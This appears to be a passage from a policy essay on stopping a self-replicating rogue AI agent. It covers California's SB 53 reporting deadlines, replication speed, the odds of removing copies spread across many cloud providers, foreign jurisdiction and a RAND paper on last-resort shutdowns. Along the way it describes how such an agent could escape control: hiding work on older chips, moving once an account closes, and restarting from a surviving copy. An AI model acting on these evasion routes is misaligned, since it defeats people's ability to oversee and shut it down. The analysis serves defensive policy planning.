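No one can use this measure soon, because current chips lack the necessary hardware. Even after a law required licences, millions of chips already in use would keep working without one, so an agent trying to hide a workload would have good reason to prefer older chips.

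### Emergency plans

In California, developers send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The office reviews them and may pass them on to other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a job or close a data centre. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control. The enacted law does not require this, although developers must publish how they respond to critical safety incidents.

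The reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days are too long for a regulator to rely on reports to stop an agent that is spreading. In the replication experiment by Air and colleagues, each new copy took about 54 minutes. At that pace, an unbroken chain would pass through about 80 machines in 72 hours and about 400 in 15 days, though most real chains would break much earlier.

A useful emergency plan would start with the operators. It would give each one a telephone number that someone answers at any hour, list which cloud companies and security agencies to call, and state what evidence an operator needs before asking another company to close an account. Operators could exchange payment details, network addresses and the names on suspicious accounts within minutes, and file the full report later. Some of that information is personal, so lawmakers would have to permit the exchange in advance.

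### Copies on many providers or abroad

Copies in many places are the hardest case because the defenders have to remove all of them. Suppose that an agent has copies with 50 cloud companies, and that each company has a 95 per cent chance of removing its copy completely. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 50 succeed is

0.95^50 ≈ 7.7 per cent

Even if each company succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only about 60 per cent. One surviving copy could start the process again, and it might have learned from how the others were removed. The companies would also need to act at nearly the same time, because an agent that saw one account close would have a reason to move.

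Finding the copies is difficult too. Cloud companies normally can't search customers' data for a particular set of weights. The owners of hacked machines may be small firms with no security staff, and some would be unreachable over a weekend.

The reporting laws help little here. State laws place the duty to report on the company that trained the model, but that company can't see what runs on other companies' machines. A cloud company that has never trained a frontier model has no duty under these laws to report a runaway copy. The developer of an open model also gives up control of the copies when it publishes the weights.

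The defenders also can't compel anyone abroad. An American order does not bind a data centre in another country, and the European Commission can fine the developer but can't send anyone to disconnect a server in a third country. The foreign government may not want to help. It might doubt the warning, particularly if it came from a rival who wanted it to switch off its own machines. If the copy was of a leading American model, the government might prefer to keep the weights and study them.

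In a 2025 paper, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered three last-resort ways to stop a rogue AI that had spread around the world: specialised software that would hunt the AI, a shutdown of the global internet, and high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics. He found that all three could do enormous damage and might still fail.
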